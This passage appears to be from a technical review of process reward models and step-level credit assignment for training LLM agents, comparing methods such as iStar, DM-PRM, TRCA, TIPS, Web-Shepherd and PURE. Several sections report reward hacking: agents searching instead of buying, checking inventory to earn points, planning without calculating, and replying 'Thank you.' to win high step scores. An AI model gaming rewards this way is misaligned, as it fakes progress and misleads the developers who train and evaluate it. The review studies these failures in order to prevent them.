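4. iStar subtracts the average step reward in the group and divides by the standard deviation. It multiplies the result by a weight α and adds it to the usual credit for the outcome.
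5. The agent trains on the combined credit.

A positive step reward means that the PRM, after training on the latest outcomes, assigns the action a higher probability than the agent did. Only the agent's own tokens count toward the reward, since the rest come from the environment.

The PRM must still infer which steps mattered from comparisons of whole attempts, so sound steps in a failed attempt can lose credit. The same happens when DPO trains an agent on whole trajectories.

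The table shows the share of tasks that models with 7 billion parameters solved, averaged over three training runs. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others. In VisualSokoban, the agent sees a picture of a puzzle and has to push boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
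| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | Not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar's gains over RLOO, 9.1 and 5.4 points, are larger than the variation between runs. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within that variation, which was 3.9 points for GiGPO and 2.8 for iStar. Training the PRM adds some computation, but collecting attempts takes up most of the training time. iStar also matched RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many updates.

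iStar can also use outcomes that only a judge can score. In SOTOPIA, two language models play characters with private goals, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well each character achieves its goal. On the hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues describe these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The partner's replies also vary in these conversations, so some of the PRM's scores may reflect luck.

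iStar's performance depends heavily on α, the weight on the step rewards. In single runs on WebShop, it solved 89.1% of tasks with α at 1, but 79.7% at 0.5 and 78.1% at 2, only slightly more than the 76.6% for RLOO alone. Scoring each token instead of each step gave 82.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to noise in the token scores, which has a larger effect in long tasks. The true gap is probably smaller than seven points, because the full method averaged 86.5% over three runs.

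### Scoring attempts without training a PRM

Oh and colleagues calculate the progress advantage from a released model and an earlier checkpoint, such as the base model, instead of using a PRM. Scoring an attempt takes one pass of the text through each model and needs no rollouts or labels.

The reference model corrects for text that is rare in general. In one example, an airline agent rightly refused to cancel a booking. The trained model assigned low probabilities to its own correct tool calls, probably because such strings are less common than ordinary prose. The reference model gave them even lower probabilities, so their progress advantage was positive.

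The main test is best-of-8 selection, in which the agent makes eight attempts at each task and the progress advantage is used to pick one. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, and AgentDojo covers office work, banking and travel bookings. In each cell, the first success rate is for Gemma4-4B and the second is for Qwen3.5-9B. Greedy decoding makes a single attempt and always takes the most probable token.

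| Tasks | Greedy decoding | Average of eight attempts | Progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 19.0%, 42.5% | 17.5%, 38.5% | 19.0%, 42.5% | 22.0%, 48.0% |
| WebShop | 32.0%, 21.0% | 41.6%, 26.4% | 45.0%, 42.0% | 53.0%, 49.0% |
| AgentDojo | 48.5%, 94.8% | 38.8%, 89.0% | 43.3%, 91.8% | 48.5%, 94.8% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 34.0%, 60.0% | 34.5%, 64.8% | 48.0%, 72.0% | 58.0%, 78.0% |
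| Average | 33.4%, 54.6% | 33.1%, 54.7% | 38.8%, 62.1% | 45.4%, 67.5% |

Average success rose from 33.4% with greedy decoding to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B, and from 54.6% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. These gains are about half of what a perfect selector could have achieved. All of the gains came from WebShop and the airline tasks. Success was the same as with greedy decoding on BFCL and lower on AgentDojo.

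The gain from selection itself is the difference between the chosen attempt's success rate and the average across all eight attempts. For Gemma4-4B on WebShop, the average was already 9.6 points higher than greedy decoding, and selection added only 3.4 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, selection added 15.6 points.

Other scoring methods did little better than picking at random. ThinkPRM-14B, a PRM trained on mathematics, averaged 33.6% and 54.9%. In a separate WebShop test with Qwen2.5-7B, the progress advantage chose a successful attempt for 35 of 100 tasks. Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, which Oh and colleagues had trained for WebShop, did so for 33, but a difference of two tasks is too small to separate the methods. The progress advantage's figure rose to 38 when the agent was trained on WebShop with GRPO and its earlier version was used as the reference.

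### Predicting success and finding mistakes

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the score could tell successful attempts from failed ones. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read each attempt and predicted whether it had succeeded.

| Agent's model | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, judge | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, judge |
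|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

On the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the judge did much better for three of the four models. The progress advantage did better for three of the four on the airline tasks, but there are only 50 of these. Qwen3-14B solved just six, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

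A model other than the agent can do the scoring. Gemma4-4B and its base model scored attempts by the two Qwen models on the airline tasks, with results of 0.754 and 0.727. Developers could therefore use a small open model to monitor an agent whose probabilities they can't see.

These tests evaluate whole attempts. To test the step scores directly, Oh and colleagues used 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, in which annotators had marked the decisive mistake. They used the lowest-scoring step as their prediction of the mistake. On attempts by hand-designed teams, this method was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for the task, although every method often picked the wrong step.

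### How far the assumptions hold

The proof assumes that the trained model is the best possible policy for its training objective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is nearly impossible to check for released models, because their developers rarely publish full training details. The log ratio also recovers the advantage for whatever reward the developers used in training. If they mostly rewarded polite answers, a high score may reflect politeness more than progress on an airline booking.

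Many training methods have no explicit penalty and instead use clipping, which limits how far each update moves the policy. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect, because a small limit on the probability ratio keeps the trained model close to the reference. But clipping normally applies to one update at a time. With a limit of 20%, an action's probability could rise from 0.3 to 0.36 in one update and pass 0.6 after four. The argument is therefore weak for a model after thousands of updates.

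The formula also requires the exact checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, and few developers release it. For the Qwen and Gemma models, Oh and colleagues used the base model instead, so the ratio also includes changes from any training between the base model and reinforcement learning, such as learning to imitate written examples.

They measured how much this mismatch matters by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two games, so that they knew the true reference. For each of 64 starting positions, they used the progress advantage to choose one of 128 attempts. In Sokoban, where every move has a fixed result, using the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. Using the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the reference was only 4.1 points better than picking at random. Averaging the weights of the base model and the final model gave a reference that closed about 60% of the gap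 between those two results. The same kind of averaging mostly made scores worse on the airline tasks, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

In FrozenLake, the agent moved in the intended direction only 80% of the time. All three references were better than random choice by similar amounts, but far from perfect. This fits the derivation, since the progress advantage measures the quality of the agent's decisions, not its luck. This is a disadvantage when choosing among finished attempts, because an attempt with good decisions still fails if the agent slips into a hole.

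Developers also have to combine the token scores into one score for the attempt. Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules, such as averaging over the tokens in each step and then taking the lowest step, and reported the best rule for each model and set of tasks. They call these results "optimistic", and picking the best rule afterward can raise the score by chance. For Gemma4-4B on the airline tasks, choosing randomly among the eight attempts at each task would solve 34.5% of the 50 tasks on average. Only 29 tasks had a successful attempt, so the standard deviation would be up to 5 points. The best of 25 independent random rules could reach about 45%, not far below the reported 48%. The actual rules overlap, so the effect is probably smaller.

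With one fixed rule for each type of test, the progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods for choosing attempts. However, Oh and colleagues selected that rule using the same results and are inconsistent about which rule it was. For predicting success, the progress advantage's average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Claude judge at 2.00.

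## Asking a language model to score the steps

A language model can read a trajectory and judge each step without any rollouts. For a 50-step trajectory, a few requests to the model can replace the 31,875 actions in the earlier example. The model's judgements serve directly as the step rewards, whereas ProVer uses a judge only to choose which steps to test.

A language model judge estimates from the text whether a step was right or useful, while rollout labels measure how often a particular policy succeeds after that step. Running more rollouts reduces the noise in their labels, but asking the judge again doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time.

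### One yes-or-no question per step

DM-PRM needs the least preparation. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, score steps with a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They use a commercial one, Jev 1.13, without any further training. Each update of the agent works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and GRPO calculates its usual credit from the outcomes.
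2. A program sends the decision model the task and the log of each attempt, with one question per step. The last line of the log states whether the attempt succeeded.
3. The decision model returns a probability p for each step.
4. The program compares p with the other steps in the group and adds the result to the GRPO credit:

step credit = (p − group average) / group standard deviation

total credit = GRPO credit + w × step credit

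The standard deviation counts as at least 0.1, so that tiny differences don't turn into large credits. The weight w is 1 in ALFWorld.

The question for ALFWorld is "did THIS step make progress toward completing the task?", followed by a definition of progress. Searching a new place, picking up a needed object and using the right appliance all count. Repeating a step, handling an irrelevant object or returning to a searched place without a reason does not. Before any training, steps that went to a new place scored 0.48 on average, steps that went back to an old one scored 0.14, and actions with no effect scored 0.06.

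In WebShop, the same formula trained the agent toward the wrong behavior. The untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so its purchases averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for its searches and 0.20 for all steps. The table shows the resulting credits, assuming a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Step | Score | Compared with all steps | Compared with the same kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
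| Typical search | 0.46 | +0.87 | 0 |
| Typical purchase | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Buying the right shoes | 0.60 | +1.33 | +1.73 |

Comparing purchases with searches makes the agent search more and buy less. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 attempts within three updates. Fan, Zheng and colleagues therefore compare each WebShop step only with other steps of the same type, and lower w to 0.3. Developers can detect the problem before training by checking whether the actions that complete a task score below average.

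### What DM-PRM adds and costs

Fan, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, now old model, and added DM-PRM to three methods. GraphGPO extends GiGPO's comparison of shared states by linking states from several attempts into a graph. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
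| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over plain GRPO are far larger than the variation between runs. Most of the other gains are smaller and less certain. On WebShop, for example, adding DM-PRM to GraphGPO gained 2.1 points, while GraphGPO's own runs varied by 3.3.

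The 13.1-point WebShop gain over GRPO may also be too high, because most of the test goals appeared in training. On goals the agent had never seen, DM-PRM raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, a gain of 7.8 points, with one run for each method.

DM-PRM helps most at the start of training, when the outcome gives little information. In the first update, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups. The step scores still separate useful actions from useless ones in these groups. GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% success in ALFWorld after 70 updates, while GiGPO took 120.

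Scoring costs $0.039 per thousand steps, or about a fifth of a cent for a 50-step trajectory. Scoring a full ALFWorld training run cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the run's time. The runs finished sooner than those with GRPO alone because the agent learned to complete tasks in fewer steps.

As a judge on four sets of error-finding problems, Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand problems, while the decision model cost $0.06 to $0.73. The comparison covers price and speed, not accuracy.

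DM-PRM needs no step labels, but its question must be worded carefully. For WebShop, Fan, Zheng and colleagues did four pilot training runs with a first version, then chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted attempts with known mistakes. The final wording includes an instruction to the decision model to treat the purchased product as the right one if the attempt succeeded. Part of the step credit in WebShop is therefore the outcome reward, passed on to the steps that chose the product. This effect seems small in ALFWorld, where the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in scores and the kind of step explained 39%.

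The credit for each step also depends on that step alone, so it can change which policy is best, unlike rewards based on the change in a measure of progress. The agent would gain credit for an action that the decision model rates as useful, even if the action never helped to complete a task.

### Rules that a model writes once

A fixed rule would take even less compute than a decision model. Fan, Zheng and colleagues tried a rule that scored an action 1 if it was valid, had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 otherwise. After 60 updates, the agent solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which scored 1 under the rule but didn't help it solve the tasks.

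Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, use rules that refer to the task. Before training, GPT-5.6 writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each environment, five of each kind:

- Evidence rules detect new information that the task needs, such as the location of an object.
- Execution rules detect completed parts of the task, such as selecting an option that the user asked for.
- Invalidity rules detect actions that fail, such as clicking a button that isn't there.

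A program fills in the details of each task, such as the colour and size of the shoes, and checks every step against the rules. Training then needs no further calls to a language model.

Each step receives two rewards. The first adds up all the rules that the step satisfies, with invalidity rules counting as negative. The second counts an evidence or execution rule only the first time that an attempt satisfies it. The combined reward is

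0.2 × first reward + 0.8 × second reward.

Suppose each rule is worth 0.2, and one execution rule covers any option that the user asked for. Choosing blue earns 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2. Choosing size 9 afterwards satisfies the same rule again and earns only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though the purchase needs both options. The smaller second reward stops the agent from collecting points by repeating itself, but it also undervalues a necessary step when the rules are too broad.

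TRCA sums the discounted rewards from later steps and compares the total with the totals for other actions taken from similar states, much as GiGPO does. The next table shows the share of tasks solved by Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
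| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 94.5% | 78.4% | 83.8% |

TRCA beat GraphGPO by about three points on WebShop and by a negligible margin on ALFWorld. On seven sets of search questions, it beat the next-best method by 1.9 points with a 3B model and 1.1 with a 7B model. These scores can't be compared directly with DM-PRM's. GRPO with the 1.5B model solved 71.4% of WebShop tasks in the TRCA tests but 59.1% in the DM-PRM tests, so the set-ups must differ.

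Zhang, Chen and colleagues found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts early in training. This figure overstates how much there is to learn, because it includes actions that were merely valid. The method also depends on an environment that reports its state clearly. A program can check whether a shop page lists a blue option, but it could not easily check whether an agent's reply to an angry customer was helpful.

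### Training a judge without step labels

A judge can also learn to assess steps from outcome labels alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains one with a method called TIPS, which is unrelated to the TIPS described earlier that uses a teacher model's probabilities. The judge reasons about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

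Nobody checks the judge's step labels. GRPO gives the same credit to everything the judge wrote, including its reasoning and the labels. If checking the steps carefully usually leads to a correct prediction, training makes careful checking more common.

The next table gives results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and is high only if both are high.

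| Judge | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Implicit PRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| SCAN, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Rollout labels | 61.7 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

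After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4B model scored higher than GPT-5.4. Training raised the judge's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't.

Fan, Cong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the reasoning reveals about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(error) − H(outcome, given the step labels).

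H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons. The second reflects how often its final prediction is wrong. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge had perfect step labels.

Suppose that right and wrong outcomes seem equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that the judge's predictions are wrong 10% of the time, which gives 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine the outcome, so the last term, the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known, might be 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. An agent, however, can take only sensible steps and still fail because it left something out. If this raises the last term to 0.5 bits, the minimum drops to 0.03 bits.

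On AgentProcessBench, a set of human-labelled agent trajectories, TIPS raised the share of trajectories in which the 4B thinking model correctly located the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. The model still failed to locate it correctly in about half of them, so the 85.2 is a result about mathematics.

Training can also improve the final prediction without improving the step labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, outcome accuracy rose quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The model had probably learned a shortcut for telling good solutions from bad ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's answers start getting shorter.

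Gadetsky and colleagues remove the outcome labels as well. Their scoring model reads several solutions in a row, with each step marked correct or incorrect, and the probabilities it assigns to those marks measure how plausible they are together. They train a PRM to choose the most plausible position for the first error in each solution. On ProcessBench, the PRM was up to 15 points more accurate than the same scoring model judging one solution at a time. This evidence also comes only from mathematics.

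### Giving the judge the answer

A judge can score steps more easily if it has information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a critic, a model that scores each turn of a conversation, and gives it information available only during training, such as the reference answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that calculates average sales, and half of all users want refunds left out. A language model that is given only the conversation can't tell whether a draft that includes refunds is right, so the best it can do is score it 0.5. If the model is also given a reference program that handles refunds the way this user wants, it can compare the draft with that program and score it 1 or 0, without having to solve the task itself.

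The extra information lets a lucky guess earn credit. Over many tasks, however, right and wrong guesses cancel out, while asking the user first raises the chance of success every time, so training still favours asking.

On ColBench, where agents work with a user on programming and web design, this approach improved success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the best competing methods. The agents didn't need the reference answers after training.

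Developers have such information when they build tasks from finished work, such as a program with tests or a question with a known answer, but not for most requests from real users. A critic that relies on it can't guide an agent on a new task, and neither can IGPO or TRACE.

### A checklist for web tasks

Developers can use the Web-Shepherd judge on new tasks, but it took the most preparation. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 40,000 preference pairs from real websites. After three hours of training, human experts wrote the instructions and demonstrated how to carry them out. Ten reviewers then removed vague instructions and demonstrations that nobody could reproduce.

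Several models proposed alternatives to the expert's action to serve as the worse action in each pair. Simple rules filtered out those that might also be valid. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each instruction, usually with three to five items.

The finished judge writes its own checklist for a new instruction. After each proposed action, it writes a short comment and estimates whether each item is done, in progress or not done. The score is the average over the items of

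P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress).

Here is how this might work when the agent chooses a colour for the shoes:

| Checklist item | Done, in progress | Score for blue | Score for black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find waterproof shoes | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Choose blue | 0.8, 0.1 for blue; 0.1, 0.1 for black | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Choose size 9 | 0, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Buy for less than $80 | 0, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
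| Average | | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The score measures visible completion of the task and has the weakness described earlier. One of the judge's most common errors was giving a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen contained the information the agent needed. The judge also sometimes invented checklist items, such as using a filter the website didn't have.

Kim, Chae and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the expert's action from five options. They counted a trajectory as correct only if the judge picked that action at every step. On WebArena tasks, the 8B version of Web-Shepherd got 85% of trajectories right and GPT-4o got 15%.

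The real difference is smaller than this gap makes it look. One wrong choice fails the whole trajectory, and every WebArena score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests there were only 20 trajectories. Web-Shepherd had also learned from pairs in which the expert's action was always the better one, while GPT-4o may sometimes have preferred a different valid action. On the larger set of tasks from Mind2Web, Web-Shepherd scored 51% to 61%, and GPT-4o with a checklist scored 5% to 12%.

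Using the scores to steer an agent is a more useful test. On WebArena-lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the agent proposed five actions at each step and took the one with the highest score.

| Judge | Agent: GPT-4o-mini | Agent: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.6% | 39.4% |

An agent can succeed less often with a weak judge than with no judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, GPT-4o's success rate fell by almost five points. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own steps without a checklist, its success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.8%.

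Running Web-Shepherd on a rented GPU cost about a tenth as much as using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and about a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. These figures leave out the cost of the training data. The GPT models are old, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence of how Web-Shepherd compares with today's best judges. Kim, Chae and colleagues did not use Web-Shepherd's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

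### How accurate step judges are

AgentProcessBench tests judges more broadly. Fan, Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 trajectories from five models, with 8,509 steps in total, covering search questions, tool calls and customer service. Annotators labelled each step as correct, neutral or wrong under the rules described earlier. They had computer science degrees and at least a year's experience with language models, and had to pass a test before they started.

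Two people labelled each trajectory and settled disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was 89.1%, and their Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.767.

The annotators could see labels from three language models, which may have influenced them. A separate group labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the original annotators on 84.1% of steps. This agreement rate is a better guide to how consistent human judgement is.

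The next table shows how often some of the 20 models tested matched the human labels, and how often they located the first error (or correctly found none).

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
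| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2% | 46.0% |

The figures in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a judge that approved every step would do as well as Qwen3-8B. About 63% of all steps are correct, according to the benchmark's statistics. In the tool-calling tasks (BFCL), about 77% of steps are correct, and only three of the 20 models scored higher than that. The tests date from early 2026, and the best current models are stronger.

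Judges tended to be too lenient, often labelling wrong steps as correct. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, because it may become clear only later whether a search was useful. In a method such as DM-PRM, leniency does little harm if it raises every score equally, because subtracting the group's average removes it. Leniency towards only certain mistakes does more harm, because those mistakes then earn positive credit.

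Imperfect step labels can still improve on judging outcomes alone. Fan, Ye and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a set of research tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only outcomes, and 64.2% when it also used step labels to choose among the attempts it expected to succeed. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the gain would be about four questions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain was only one question.

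Newer tests suggest that judges need to check the record of what happened as well as the agent's account of it. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that read only the request and the final reply missed faults that the same model found when told to check each step. *OmniStepBench* (2026) scores whole tasks, but its audit of a judge found 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support. In many of these cases, the judge treated the work as done when the agent was stuck in a loop or had only written text that looked like a tool call.

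Steps are also hard to score when the agent operates a computer through its screen. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.0 overall on CUARewardBench, which labels the key good and bad actions in desktop tasks. The model recognised 53.8% of the good actions and 50.0% of the bad ones, which is close to guessing, although it is a small and old model. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sets a harder task, with trajectories of hundreds of steps. The judge has to identify which of dozens of subgoals each step serves, whether that subgoal is still feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it.

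Wrong steps can also be rare, which makes a judge's warnings less reliable. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduced CUAStepBench, in which people labelled about 5,000 steps from 278 computer tasks and found only about 500 errors. A judge that approved every step would be right 90% of the time without finding any errors. A judge that correctly classified 90% of the good steps and 90% of the bad ones would catch about 450 errors but also raise about 450 false alarms, so if developers used it to block an agent's actions, about half of the blocked actions would be sound.

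## How step rewards mislead, and whether they still supervise the process

A judge that overrates certain steps does limited damage when it scores a fixed set of trajectories. It does more damage in reinforcement learning, because the agent learns to take the overrated steps more often, as happened in Choudhury's experiments. Even with exact scores, training can go wrong if it adds them up in the wrong way.

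### Why summing values rewards delay

Suppose an agent in the simulated shop has a 0.8 chance of success. In attempt A, it rereads the product description ten times, which doesn't change that chance, and then buys the wrong shoes. In attempt B, it takes three useful steps and succeeds.

| | Attempt A (fails) | Attempt B (succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Value after each step | 0.8 ten times, then 0 | 0.85, 0.9, 1 |
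| Sum of values | 8.0 | 2.75 |
| Change in value at each step | 0 ten times, then −0.8 | +0.05, +0.05, +0.1 |
| Sum of changes | −0.8 | +0.2 |

If the reward for each step is that step's value, the failed attempt earns almost three times as much as the successful one. A success bonus above 5.25 would put the successful attempt ahead here, but an agent could still outearn it by repeating steps. An agent that reread the page 40 times would collect 32, and the bonus would have to exceed 29.25.

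If the reward for each step is the change in value, rereading gets no reward. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is the outcome minus the starting value, which is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for A and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for B.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this result. They let developers choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each situation. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

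F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Adding F to the task's own reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that F shifts the value of every action by the same amount:

Q(s, a) with shaping = Q(s, a) without shaping − Φ(s).

Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions stays the same. In lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that this equation holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

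If Φ is a PRM's predicted value, the task's reward plus F is the TD error described earlier. Klassen notes that the value under the best policy would be an ideal potential, because each action's immediate reward would then reflect its consequences.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of extra reward may change the best policy unless the developers know more about the task. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short road. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 and moves away carry no extra penalty, riding one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = +1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, going back subtracts 3, so the same loop loses 2, as it did without the bonus. The slides quote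 a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle earned rewards for riding towards a goal and learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

### Where the guarantee stops

The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose developers discount later rewards by 0.9 per step but leave γ out of F. An agent that raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and then lowers it back to 0.5 earns 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 = +0.03 despite making no net progress. The potential must also be zero at the end of every attempt. If the PRM's last prediction stays in the sum, the agent earns something for finishing in a state that only looks successful.

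Standardising the rewards can also break the guarantee. IGPO subtracts the group's average step reward from every step and then adds up the rewards that follow. If the average is +0.1, each extra step lowers the agent's total by 0.1, which favours short attempts, whereas a negative average favours longer ones.

The theorem covers a fixed potential, but developers often retrain a PRM along with the agent. Suppose the old PRM's score of 0.6 is added when the agent arrives in a situation, and the new PRM's score of 0.4 is subtracted when it leaves. The scores no longer cancel, so the agent gains 0.2 of unearned reward. Scoring each situation once and using that score for both steps restores the cancellation within an attempt. It doesn't help a separate value model that learned from the old rewards, because its predictions still have the old potential subtracted from them.

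Even with a fixed potential, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. An accurate PRM therefore gives the agent good initial estimates, while a poor one gives it errors to unlearn.

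### Counting only the worst step

Changes in value make sense only if the PRM predicts value. Many PRMs for mathematics predict correctness instead, and training usually adds their scores together. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this addition for most of the failures they saw. Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step:

credit for step t = the lowest score from step t onwards, if t is at or before the worst step; otherwise 0.

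The table applies both rules to a wrong solution with invented scores, before training subtracts any baseline.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Outlines a plan | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Chooses a formula | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Builds on the error | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

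The sum makes the opening steps more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model can raise its score by planning and never calculating. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen in training. The minimum penalises everything up to the error, much as an outcome reward would. (In practice, PURE uses a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. In this example, the error would get 88% of the weight.)

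They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. For the last row, a program also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

| Reward | 7B | Math-7B | Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
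| PRM only, by minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM by minimum, plus 10% of final answers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The step rewards matched the accuracy of outcome rewards on MATH in about 30% of the training steps. The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 points of its five-point lead over final answers alone come from one set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the difference is nine answers.

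The contrast with summing is much clearer. Both runs that summed the scores collapsed at training step 25, even the one that also checked some final answers. By step 80, their average accuracy was about 30%, well below the untrained model's.

PURE only delayed failure when the PRM was the sole source of reward. In the Math-7B run, PRM scores kept rising after step 270 while accuracy fell sharply, and every PRM-only run eventually failed in this way. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed.

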